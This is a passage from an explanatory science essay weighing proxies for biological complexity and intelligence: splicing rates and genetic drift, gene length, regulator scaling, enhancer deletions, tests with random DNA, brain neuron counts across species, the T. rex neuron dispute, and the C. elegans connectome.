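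Natural selection reliably removes a harmful mutation only if its effect is large enough to outweigh chance. Biologists compare the two by multiplying *s*, the mutation's effect on reproductive success, by *Ne*, the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. When the product is far below 1, the mutation's fate depends mostly on chance. If a mutation reduces reproductive success by one part in a million, the product is 10 in an effective population of 10 million, and selection will usually eliminate the mutation. In an effective population of 10,000, the product is 0.01, and the mutation can spread by genetic drift. Large, long-lived animals tend to have small populations, so by this argument they should accumulate more slightly faulty splicing signals and make more splicing errors.

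Bénitière and colleagues measured alternative splicing in 15 vertebrate and 38 insect species, using nearly 1,000 genes that animals share. They had no direct figures for long-term population size, so they used body length, lifespan and a genetic measure of how well selection had removed harmful changes to proteins. By all three measures, alternative splicing was more common in species whose populations were probably smaller. The highest rate was 3.8% per intron, in a leafcutter bee, compared with 3.4% in humans.

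These correlations alone can't settle the question, because large, long-lived animals also tend to have more cell types. Better evidence comes from which splice variants are likely to work. A cell reads the coding part of an RNA message three letters at a time, so moving a splice point by a multiple of three letters leaves the rest of the message readable, while any other shift garbles it. Random errors should therefore keep the message readable about a third of the time. It stayed readable in 30 to 40% of the rarest variants and 60 to 70% of the most abundant ones.

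Most splice variants are rare, and these rare variants accounted for the higher overall rate of alternative splicing in vertebrates. At introns with at least one abundant variant, where useful splicing is more likely, vertebrates had less alternative splicing than insects. Genetic differences between individuals fit this pattern. In fruit flies, the splice sites of abundant variants differ between individuals much less than comparable DNA does, which suggests that selection protects them. Humans show little sign of such protection.

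Chen and colleagues had tested for drift. Using population estimates for 12 species, they found that splicing still correlated with cell type number (coefficient about 0.7) after they controlled for population size. In four species, they also found more splicing in heavily used genes. If drift were the cause, those genes should have less, because errors in them waste more resources and are selected against more strongly.

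Bénitière and colleagues reply that Chen and colleagues used unsuitable population estimates, which they had inferred from genetic diversity. Diversity also depends on the mutation rate, which is about 65 times higher in humans than in yeast. It also reflects fairly recent population size, whereas faulty splicing signals build up over much longer periods. When Bénitière and colleagues looked only at introns without abundant variants, they found less splicing in heavily used genes in 52 of 53 species. When they included all introns, the pattern was more mixed, and fruit flies showed the reverse. Useful splicing in some heavily used genes could explain both teams' results.

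Drift better explains most of the variation in splicing among animals. The evidence for it includes several predictions that could have failed, while the control for drift relied on 12 species and a doubtful measure of population size. Splicing may still help make new cell types. Bénitière and colleagues didn't analyse cell type numbers, and even misspliced messenger RNAs can be useful, since cells sometimes destroy them to reduce a gene's expression. But if most of the extra variants are errors, splicing could predict cell type number very well without causing it.

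### Gene length as a measure of complexity

A more recent proposal uses average gene length, including introns, as the proxy. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues calculated this average for 33,627 genomes in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025). About 95% of the genomes came from bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus. In these organisms, longer genes make longer proteins. Once the average gene exceeds about 1,500 bases, protein length levels off at around 500 amino acids, and further growth in gene length is almost all non-coding. The average human gene has 68,287 bases and the average zebrafish gene 31,084. Zebrafish have more genes than humans, 25,432 in this dataset, so gene length produces the expected ranking but gene number doesn't.

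Muro and colleagues call average gene length "a good surrogate of organismal complexity". But their main text has no separate measure of complexity, such as the number of cell types. It arranges broad groups of organisms by how long ago they split from the line that led to humans, so birds come before mammals, and primates come last. This ordering measures kinship with humans, and one based on kinship with birds would put birds last instead.

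Average gene length may also partly reflect genome size (the C-value). Introns tend to be longer in animals with larger genomes, as Yang and colleagues note, so whatever enlarges a genome can lengthen its genes too. Lungfish and salamanders would be a good test. If their genes turn out to be much longer than human genes, average gene length will rank them above humans in complexity, as genome size did.

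In *Beyond gene length*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared exons, the pieces of a gene that remain after the cell removes the introns, across 2,683 eukaryotic genomes. The average number of exons per gene kept rising after protein length had levelled off, then flattened at about ten. In principle, each extra exon could multiply the ways of splicing a gene. But in humans, mice, zebrafish and thale cress, the number of known variants grew far more slowly than the number of possible combinations, so most possible variants, like most possible pairs of proteins, apparently don't exist.

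### Regulators in bacteria and archaea

A total gene count hides differences in the kinds of genes a genome contains. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the use of particular genes. Martínez-Núñez, Poot-Hernandez and colleagues (2013), in *Increments and Duplication Events of Enzymes and Transcription Factors*, counted these genes in 794 genomes of bacteria and archaea. The number of transcription factors grew roughly as the total number of genes raised to the power 1.8, so a genome with twice as many genes has about 3.5 times as many transcription factors. The fitted formula gives about 40 transcription factors for a microbe with 2,000 genes, 140 for 4,000 genes, and 490 for 8,000.

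The number of enzymes grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.78, so doubling the number of genes multiplies the number of enzymes by only about 1.7. Martínez-Núñez and colleagues compare a genome to a toolbox. A microbe with many enzymes can often reuse them for a new chemical task, so it needs fewer new ones, but it still has to control when to use them. According to the formulas, genomes with more than about 9,700 genes add regulators faster than enzymes as they grow.

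This growth has limits. Itzkovitz, Tlusty and Alon (2006), in *Coding limits on the number of transcription factors*, quote a similar exponent of 1.9 for bacteria and archaea, but only 1.3 for eukaryotes. They also found that most families of regulators stop growing. The winged helix family, for example, rarely exceeds 300 members even in very large genomes.

The proposed explanation for the limit is that there are too few distinct sequences for regulators to bind. A winged helix protein recognises a site by about six bases, which allows 4⁶ / 2 = 2,048 different sequences, divided by two because DNA has two strands. If each protein also accepts any sequence that differs from its own by one base, it covers 19 sequences, which leaves room for only about 100 proteins that never bind to each other's sites. The actual maximum is higher because some overlap is tolerable, especially between proteins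 with similar jobs. In yeast, 14% of all pairs of regulators controlled many of the same genes, compared with over half of the pairs with similar binding sequences. Zinc finger proteins largely avoid the limit because they can chain together many units that each recognise three bases.

The exponent of 1.8 also depends on what researchers count as a regulator. Gondhalekar, Kempes and McGlynn (2023), in *Scaling of Protein Function across the Tree of Life*, analysed a larger sample, including 3,726 bacterial genomes, and found that the number of genes in the category "transcription" grew almost in proportion to the total, with an exponent of 1.01. In archaea the exponent was 0.88 for smaller genomes and 1.28 for larger ones. Their database sorts genes differently, and they counted only distinct sequences. Counting this way could explain part of the difference, since Martínez-Núñez and colleagues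 had found that large genomes often gain regulators by enlarging existing families.

Even with the steeper exponent, the formula would give a human and a worm the same number of regulators if each had 20,000 genes, because, like the formula for pairs, it depends only on the number of genes. If regulation explains the difference between the two species, the difference must come from which regulators each has and where they act on its DNA.

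## Experiments that change DNA or its regulation

Researchers can test how much regulation matters by deleting or adding a stretch of DNA and observing the effect on a cell or animal.

### How a regulatory switch works

Nearly all the cells in an animal's body have the same genes, but a liver cell and a muscle cell use different ones. To use a gene, a cell first makes an RNA copy of it, a step called transcription. The enzyme that copies protein-coding genes, RNA polymerase II, starts at the promoter, a stretch of DNA at the beginning of the gene. A set of general helper proteins loads the enzyme there. Most of these helpers can't recognise particular DNA sequences, as *A unified model for yeast transcript definition* (de Boer, van Bakel and colleagues, 2014) points out, so other signals have to guide them to the promoter.

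Many of those signals work by controlling access. DNA winds around spools of protein, which get in the way of transcription, and promoters usually have a gap between spools. Animals also have enhancers, which are regulatory switches that can lie far from the gene they control. An enhancer turns on a gene roughly as follows:

1. Transcription factors in the cell attach to short sequences in the enhancer.
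2. They attract other proteins, which loosen the packaging of the DNA.
3. The DNA folds so that the enhancer comes close to the promoter, where its proteins help to load RNA polymerase II.
4. The enzyme moves along the gene and makes an RNA copy, which the cell uses to make the protein.

Suppose an enhancer activates a gene only when factors A and B are present and C is absent. Cells in a developing hind limb contain A and B but not C, so they transcribe the gene. Cells in the forelimb have the same DNA but contain only A, so they don't.

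Ten regulators that can each be on or off allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Adding an eleventh increases the number of regulators by 10% but doubles the number of states to 2,048. A gene's switches also need a rule that determines whether the gene is on or off in each state. For ten regulators there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Two animals with the same regulators could therefore use their genes very differently.

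Like the number of possible protein pairs, 1,024 is an upper limit, and a cell may never enter most of those states. Combinations also matter less for some tasks than for others. De Boer's team trained a program to distinguish yeast promoters from other DNA using 15 sequence features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.908 when the features could interact and 0.901 when it just added up their effects. However, this tested where transcription starts in a single-celled organism, and combinations may matter more in determining which tissues use a gene.

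### The stickleback's missing spines

Threespine sticklebacks normally have prominent pelvic spines, but some freshwater populations have lost them. David Kingsley's group at Stanford traced the loss to DNA near *Pitx1*, a gene for a transcription factor that helps build hind fins in fish and hind limbs in other vertebrates. According to *Primer and interviews*, a review of research on how body form evolves, the group found a switch of 2,500 bases about 23,000 bases from the gene. When they joined the switch to a gene for a fluorescent protein, the fish's pelvis glowed. When they put the switch, joined to a working copy of *Pitx1*, into fish with reduced pelvises, the pelvic structures returned. Deletions overlapped the switch in nine of 13 populations with reduced pelvises and in none of 21 populations with complete ones.

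The deletions lie outside the gene, so the fish can still make the normal Pitx1 protein in other parts of the body. *Pitx1* also helps form the pituitary gland, so losing the whole gene would probably do much more damage. One gene can have several switches for the same region of the body. In *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution*, Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018) found another pelvic switch in mice, on the opposite side of the gene.

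Regulatory changes may explain other cases of fin loss too. Chen, Turakhia and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution*, compared 36 fish species and found 1,614 stretches of DNA that most fish with complete fins share but that at least two separate groups with reduced fins have lost. One was part of the *Pitx1* switch. Only 9.5% of the stretches overlapped protein-coding DNA, though that is still more than the roughly 2% of a typical vertebrate genome that codes for proteins. About half of the 286 stretches old enough to be shared with zebrafish overlapped protein-coding DNA.

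Another stretch of DNA matched the loss of pelvic fins even more closely than the *Pitx1* switch did, so the team expected it to be active in the pelvis. In live sticklebacks it was active in the tail fin instead. The species without pelvic fins also had reduced tails, so the comparison across species couldn't separate the two traits.

### Deleting DNA from mice

Deleting a long stretch of DNA may have no visible effect, even though deleting a short regulatory switch can remove a body part. Nobrega, Zhu and colleagues deleted 1.5 million bases from one line of mice and 845,000 from another (*Megabase deletions of gene deserts result in viable mice*, 2004). Both stretches came from gene deserts, long regions with no known genes. Mice missing both copies of either stretch were born in the expected numbers and matched their normal siblings in growth, 25-week survival, 18 blood tests and the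 appearance of their organs. The team also measured the activity of nine neighbouring genes in 12 tissues, and only 2 of the 108 measurements differed. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five differences.

The deleted DNA included 1,243 non-coding stretches that humans and mice share. The deletion team tested 15 of the most similar stretches in mouse embryos, and only one consistently turned on a test gene, although biologists often treat such similarity as a sign of function, as the pufferfish team did with coding DNA.

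The mice may still have been slightly worse off, as Nobrega and colleagues acknowledge. With about 300 offspring in each line, a shortfall of less than about a fifth would have been hard to distinguish from chance. In a large population, natural selection can remove a deletion that reduces reproductive success by far less than that.

A later experiment from the same laboratory deleted DNA that seemed much more likely to matter. In *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007) removed four stretches that are identical in humans, mice and rats and that act as enhancers near important genes. All four lines of mice were viable and fertile. In Berkeley Lab's *Ultraconserved elements in the genome* (2007), Ahituv suggests that other enhancers may have done the same job. If so, deleting a single enhancer can fail to reveal its function.

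Animals can also look healthy despite large changes in a gene's activity. *Mice deficient of Myc super-enhancer region reveal differential control mechanism* describes mice that lacked 365,000 bases near the gene *Myc*. They looked and bred normally, but *Myc* was much less active in parts of their intestines.

Other gene deserts are essential. Mouse embryos need the one near the gene *Shox2* to survive, according to *A gene desert required for regulatory control of pleiotropic Shox2 expression*. Deleting this desert roughly halved the gene's activity in the limbs and reduced activity even more in parts of the face. The two deserts that Nobrega and colleagues deleted therefore can't represent all the others, especially since those two made up less than 0.1% of the mouse genome.

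### Adding DNA that never evolved as a switch

The ENCODE project, which maps activity across the human genome, reported that cells transcribe at least 75% of it. Some biologists took this as evidence that much of the genome has a function. Critics reply that cells may transcribe DNA by accident. *Genomic indicators of gene function* explains that these critics count an activity as a function only if it affects survival and reproduction or natural selection has preserved it. In 2013, the biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting long stretches of random DNA into cells to find out how much activity to expect by accident.

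Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*. They took a human sequence of about 101,000 bases that contains the gene *HPRT1* and built a copy with the bases in reverse order. The copy had the same bases in the same proportions but lost the genetic information that depends on their order. They put both versions into yeast and into mouse embryonic stem cells.

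Yeast transcribed both versions widely. Each had about three times as many transcription start sites as an equal length of yeast's own DNA. To test whether the sites could be useful, the team took yeast that couldn't make the nutrient histidine and placed the missing gene next to eight of these sites. All eight let the yeast grow without added histidine.

In the mouse cells, the normal version worked as it does in human cells, but the reversed version was silent at both places in the genome where the team put it. It produced at most four detected RNA fragments, while gene-free stretches of mouse DNA of about the same length typically produce 10 to 30. The reversed sequence also carried a chemical mark that cells use to silence DNA. Reversal had created many extra pairs of C followed by G, which attract this mark, so the team built another version with no such pairs. That version lacked the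 mark but was still silent.

The reversed version was silent even though software found 19,782 possible binding sites for mouse transcription factors in it, about 80% as many as in the normal version. Mouse cells apparently need a more specific arrangement of sites, so counting them is a poor guide to activity.

The experiment shows that in yeast, activity alone is almost no evidence of function, because a sequence with no evolved signals is active anyway. In mouse stem cells, activity is better evidence that a sequence is special, but the experiment tested only one sequence in one kind of mouse cell. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* notes that random DNA rarely turns on genes in early fruit fly embryos but readily does so later, and the same could be true of mice.

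### Random promoters in yeast

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions*, measured accidental activity in yeast much more systematically. They made over 100,000 yeast strains, each with a different random 120-base sequence in place of a promoter and a short barcode next to it. The number of RNA copies of each barcode showed how active its random sequence was. 63% of the sequences worked as promoters in a rich growth medium, and 41% in a sparse one.

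Most were weak. In the rich medium, 90% were less active than about four fifths of yeast's own promoters, and only about 1 in 4,000 was significantly stronger than the typical yeast promoter. Xu and colleagues then compared this accidental activity with the transcription of DNA between yeast genes. Accidental activity and spillover from neighbouring genes could explain all but 1 to 5% of that transcription.

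Even so, accidental transcription can produce a lot of RNA. Gvozdenov (2023) found that random DNA in yeast produced RNA at levels comparable to real genes, although the cells broke this RNA down faster. Transcription started at many places in the random DNA, so many weak promoters may together have produced as much RNA as a few strong ones.

### How much human activity is noise

Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) tried to extend these tests to the whole human genome in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*. They used an AI model that predicts from a DNA sequence where human cells will start transcription. The model predicted about 2.3 million starting points for the normal genome, close to the number in laboratory data. It predicted 523,000 (23% as many) for the reversed genome and only 101 for the most thoroughly shuffled version.

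If the model is right, chance explains at most about a quarter of the starting points in the human genome. It's hard to know how far to trust the model on DNA so unlike its training data. It correctly predicted that Camellato's reversed sequences would be silent, but a model that underestimated the activity of all unfamiliar DNA would have predicted this too.

Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026), in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, studied human cells that carry about 40% of the thale cress genome, or around 50 million bases. The cells transcribed the plant DNA more sparsely than human DNA, and mostly from places unrelated to the plant's genes. They also spliced some of the RNA at sites that resembled splice signals only by chance. For human genes, Pickrell, Pai and colleagues (2010), in *Noisy Splicing Drives mRNA Isoform Diversity in Human Cells*,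 estimated a splicing error rate of about 0.7% per intron.

In a December 2025 post on his blog, Sandwalk, Moran describes the sceptics' prediction that random DNA will be full of the same kinds of activity that ENCODE reported. The plant DNA was active, as predicted, but less so than human DNA, so noise probably doesn't explain all the activity in human DNA.

The extra activity in human DNA is not necessarily useful either. Adey and colleagues suggest that common types of mutation may happen to create sequences that start transcription. Ganley told Cai (2026, *“Dark” or “Junk”?*) that future tests might limit how much transcription this could explain overall, but would probably not show whether a particular RNA is there because of mutation or selection.

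### Does regulation explain complexity?

Eric Davidson, who studied gene regulation in sea urchin embryos, and Sean Carroll, who studied fruit flies and butterflies, argued that animals differ in form largely because they regulate similar genes differently. This could explain why gene number is a weak guide to complexity. Their argument could still be true even if much of the human genome has no function, since even 5% of the genome is more than three times as much DNA as codes for protein, which would leave room for regulation.

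The stickleback experiments support Davidson and Carroll's view on a small scale by showing that changing one switch can change an animal's body without changing a protein. But they compare members of a single species, and the change removes a structure. Building a new organ might require many new switches as well as new proteins. Ideally, one would measure how much of the difference between a worm and a human comes from regulation by replacing all the worm's switches while leaving its proteins unchanged, but nobody can do this.

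Counting active stretches of DNA in each species wouldn't settle the question either. Camellato and colleagues note that yeast and humans each transcribe roughly three quarters of their genomes. Nearly all the transcription between genes could be accidental in yeast, while much of it may not be in humans, so similar fractions can reflect very different amounts of regulation.

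## Neuron counts and cognition across animals

Neurons produce behaviour far more directly than genes build bodies, so a neuron count might be a better guide to an animal's cleverness than a gene count is to its complexity. Testing this became much easier in 2005, when the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count the neurons in a whole brain. Herculano-Houzel has since argued that cognitive ability depends mainly on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex.

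### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

The 2005 method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it as follows:

1. They cut the tissue into blocks and ground each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
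2. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, measured the volume of liquid and shook it to spread the nuclei evenly.
3. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope and scaled up to the full volume.
4. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to find the share that were neurons.

If a block yields 200 million nuclei and 30% of those checked carry the marker, it had 60 million neurons.

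The older method, stereology, counts cells inside small frames placed on thin slices of brain. It preserves the tissue's layout, but a few frames can give a misleading total when some regions are much denser than others. Dissolving the tissue avoids that problem but misses a few kinds of neuron that lack the protein NeuN. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these as too rare to affect totals for large regions.

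### How firm the human figure is

The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71 by Herculano-Houzel's group. It replaced a figure of 100 billion that had no clear source. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four individual counts from the published summary, and they ranged from 79 to 95 billion. He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average:

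mean ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation (8.1 billion neurons), n is the number of brains, and t is a multiplier that gets larger as samples get smaller. For four brains, t is 3.18, which gives 86 ± 13 billion neurons, or 73 to 99 billion.

The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, from Lent's group, covered five women aged 71 to 84. They averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The men's brains were heavier, and correcting in proportion to weight would raise the women's average to about 79 billion. But the two lightest women's brains had the most neurons, so that correction is hard to justify. Age might also explain the women's lower average, although researchers now think the cortex loses few neurons in normal ageing.

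Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure against criticisms of the sample size and method. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* also gives it some support, placing the 2009 result in the normal range once the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, is left out. Still, the average of all nine dissolved brains is about 76 billion, and 86 billion is an uncertain estimate for people in general. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a human with an elephant or a monkey.

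### The case for cortical neurons

Elephants and many whales have heavier brains than humans, which is evidence against the idea that brain weight determines intelligence. Researchers traditionally accounted for this by comparing an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Herculano-Houzel instead argues that brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of neurons.

The difference is largest between primates and other mammals. In fits reported by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, cortical mass scales with the number of neurons to the power 1.58 in non-primates, but only 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 38 times heavier in non-primates and about 12 times heavier in primates. Neuron density falls as the cortex gets larger in non-primates, but much less so in primates.

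In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate cortex of its mass. Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many. On this view, humans are the cleverest animals because they have the most cortical neurons, and they have the most because they are primates with unusually large brains.

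Counting neurons only in the cortex gives a very different result from counting them in the whole brain. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, so most of the neurons in a whole-brain count are in the cerebellum. Neuroscientists associate the cortex with flexible behaviour and have traditionally linked the cerebellum with movement.

### Elephants, whales, crows and bees

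| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | – | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (stereology: 12.8 billion) |
| Pilot whale | – | about 3 billion predicted (stereology: over 37 billion) |
| Giraffe | – | 1.7 billion |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no cortex |

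In 2014 Herculano-Houzel's group counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times as many as a human brain has. Only 5.6 billion were in the cortex, and the cerebellum had about 45 times as many. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls predicting as few as 3 billion neurons in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum. The cortex had nearly twice as many as that, and the cerebellum about twelve times as many. The elephant ranks far above humans by whole-brain count but below the great apes by cortical count.

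Whales and dolphins looked like a more serious problem for her theory. Stereological estimates were 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise, and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, a large member of the dolphin family. The pilot whale's count was more than twice the human number. But when Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, dissolved half of one minke whale's brain and doubled the result, they estimated only 3.2 billion. That is close to the 3.4 billion they would expect in a non-primate cortex of that mass. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion.

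They blame the earlier figure on sparse sampling. The stereology team used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But sparse sampling doesn't fully explain a fourfold gap. Counting 215 neurons at random gives an error of only about 7%. Uneven density would add to that error, but even the densest block in the new study had only 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and a total of 12.8 billion would require an average of about 11,300.

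The new count is still more convincing for the minke whale because it covered every part of a hemisphere. The question remains open for dolphins because no one has yet dissolved one of their brains to count the neurons. If the pilot whale figure is also four times too high, the true number is about 9 billion, fewer than in humans but slightly more than in gorillas.

Crows and parrots are good evidence against using brain weight as a proxy for cognitive ability. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* notes that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the birds matched great apes at resisting the urge to grab food through a transparent barrier.

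But high neuron density doesn't fully explain that result. According to TetZoo's *T. rex the Tool Maker*, a giraffe has 1.7 billion cerebral neurons, more than any crow, and a gorilla has more than four times as many as the giraffe. Either crows use their neurons more effectively than apes do in this task, or the task is too easy to reveal a difference between them.

Honeybees have only about a million neurons, yet they can learn to choose a pattern that matches one they have just seen. Bumblebees can learn to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Some tasks that look demanding evidently require few neurons. Bees and mammals differ too much in their neurons and wiring for a simple comparison, so these results don't show that extra neurons are useless to a mammal.

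### A test of 36 species

Most claims about brains and intelligence are based on combined results from different experiments. For *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues instead gave the same two tasks to 567 mammals and birds from 36 species.

In the first task, an animal found food in container A three times. It then saw the food go into A again and move to B, and had to search in B. In the second, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to reach around to the end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

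Absolute brain volume was the best predictor among the brain measures, accounting for 43 to 60% of the variation between species in cylinder scores and in the average of the two tasks. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for 3% of the variation in the average, although an older index of relative size, the encephalization quotient, accounted for 33%.

Brain volume predicted scores on the container task much less well because the Asian elephant, the animal with the largest brain, had the lowest score. Without the elephant, brain volume was a strong predictor. Among the 13 non-primate species, however, it didn't significantly predict scores even with the elephant excluded.

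The results were clearer among the 23 primate species, where brain volume accounted for 55 to 68% of the variation. A model that also included the variety of foods a species eats accounted for 80% of the variation in primates' average scores, and dietary variety had the larger independent effect. Group size had no detectable effect, despite a popular theory that primates evolved large brains to cope with social life.

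Researchers dispute how much these tasks reveal about intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that suppressing a movement is only one form of self-control. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyzed the container task and found that only monkeys and apes beat chance. It also says that the original study found a link with brain size only in that group. That fits the container results, but the non-primates showed a link on the cylinder task and in their average scores.

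MacLean and colleagues measured brain volumes because too few species had neuron counts. They suggested that animals with larger brains may do better partly because they have more neurons. That guess is reasonable among primates, whose cortical neurons stay densely packed in species with larger brains, but poor for comparing a primate with an elephant.

Cortical neuron counts don't fully explain the elephant result either. If the Asian elephant has about as many cortical neurons as its African relative, it should have done at least as well as a typical monkey. Herculano-Houzel suggests in Nautilus that elephants may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the part involved in such decisions.

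### The Tyrannosaurus dispute

*Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, 2022) applied neuron counts to animals whose behaviour nobody can test. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which includes the cortex, or its equivalent in birds and reptiles, and areas that process smell.

Herculano-Houzel first estimated each dinosaur's brain mass from the space inside its skull. She then compared brain mass with body mass to decide whether the species was more like living birds or living reptiles, and estimated its neuron count from the group it matched. This choice matters a great deal because birds have far more neurons per gram of brain than reptiles. *Tyrannosaurus rex* matched the birds, which gave it an estimated 3.3 billion neurons in the telencephalon, about as many as a baboon. In the 2023 journal version, she suggested that such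 dinosaurs had the biological capacity to "use and craft tools, and develop a culture".

Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *How smart was T. rex?*, challenged every stage of this argument. Crocodile brains fill only part of the braincase, and the team thought the same was true of *T. rex*. Kreier (2024), in *How smart was T. rex?*, reports that a smaller brain cut the estimate from 3.3 to 1.2 billion neurons, even if the neurons were packed as densely as a bird's. Assuming reptile density instead reduced it to between 245 and 360 million. The team also pointed out that Herculano-Houzel had classed one pterosaur as warm-blooded and another as cold-blooded from their brain size, although palaeontologists now consider them the same species.

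Herculano-Houzel told Kreier that she had allowed for the brain not filling the skull. She said her critics had made a "fatal mistake" by including birds such as pelicans and penguins, whose brains scale differently with body size.

A separate group's paper, *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, estimates that *T. rex* had about 378 million neurons, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. The estimate uses the reptile pattern and the position of *T. rex* on the evolutionary tree. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the reptile pattern is the right one. The choice between the bird and reptile patterns accounts for most of the gap between the two sides, and *T. rex* falls between birds and reptiles in relative brain size.

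In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) criticised both sides for oversimplifying. They argued that the debate had largely ignored what cognition is for and underestimated how hard it is to infer neuron numbers from fossils. They also drew on the idea that warm-blooded animals evolved more elaborate brains to find enough food.

The critics replied that December in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025). They listed several extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded but show no sign of enlarged brains like those of birds and mammals. They also withdrew their 2024 argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are no more intelligent, because the new minke whale count had undermined it. Both teams agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too imprecise to show how intelligent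 the animals were.

The lower figures for *T. rex* seem more likely, but even 3.3 billion neurons would be weak evidence of baboon-like intelligence. Caspar and colleagues report that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in the number of neurons in the telencephalon across living mammals. An animal weighing several tonnes might have billions of neurons because it has a large body to sense and move. Amy Balanoff, an evolutionary biologist who took part in neither study, told Kreier that many of the neurons in *T. rex* would have processed smells.

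### Choosing which neurons to count

Counting only cortical neurons helps Herculano-Houzel's theory because it excludes the elephant's enormous cerebellum. The neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke had already argued for counting cortical neurons in 2005, and she predicted a low cortical count before she had the elephant data, so she didn't invent the restriction to explain the elephant away.

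The later adjustments are less convincing. The suggestion about prefrontal neurons came after elephants failed the container task, so it needs a separate test. For birds, researchers count neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to the cortex, while the *T. rex* estimate covered the whole telencephalon. Leaving out the cerebellum is also debatable, since Caspar and colleagues cite research in which cerebellum size predicted behaviour but forebrain size did not.

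Looking only at primates is easier to justify than removing the elephant. Primates' brain volume closely tracks their neuron number, so volume should be a better predictor among them, and that expectation doesn't depend on the test scores. MacLean and colleagues looked at primates separately for a different reason, because they had tested more of them than any other group. They removed the elephant in response to its score, though they reported the results both with and without it. A good fit among primates also doesn't show how to compare a monkey with a crow.

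The most direct test would use measured neuron counts and account for similarities between related species. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study of cognition that did both. It found that neuron counts predicted how often bird species invent new ways of feeding in the wild, but absolute and relative counts were both predictive.

Within single species, the results conflict. Guppies bred for larger brains have performed better, as expected, but a study of laboratory mice found no link between an individual's neuron count and its performance.

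## What wiring maps and recordings add to neuron counts

Two animals with the same number of neurons could have them connected in different ways. A connectome, which is a map of every neuron and synapse, records those connections. If behaviour depends mainly on wiring, a connectome should let researchers predict what an animal's neurons will do.

Most worms of the species *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites with exactly 302 neurons, and biologists traced the connections between these neurons with electron microscopes decades ago. Yet according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, this wiring map doesn't predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

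### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the wiring with the signals that travel through it. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head for responses. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response.

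A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the team needed a simulation to predict responses from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and used gene activity to guess whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than assuming the same average response for every pair. Many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, while some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

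Wrong guesses about the strength or sign of connections could explain this. The team therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

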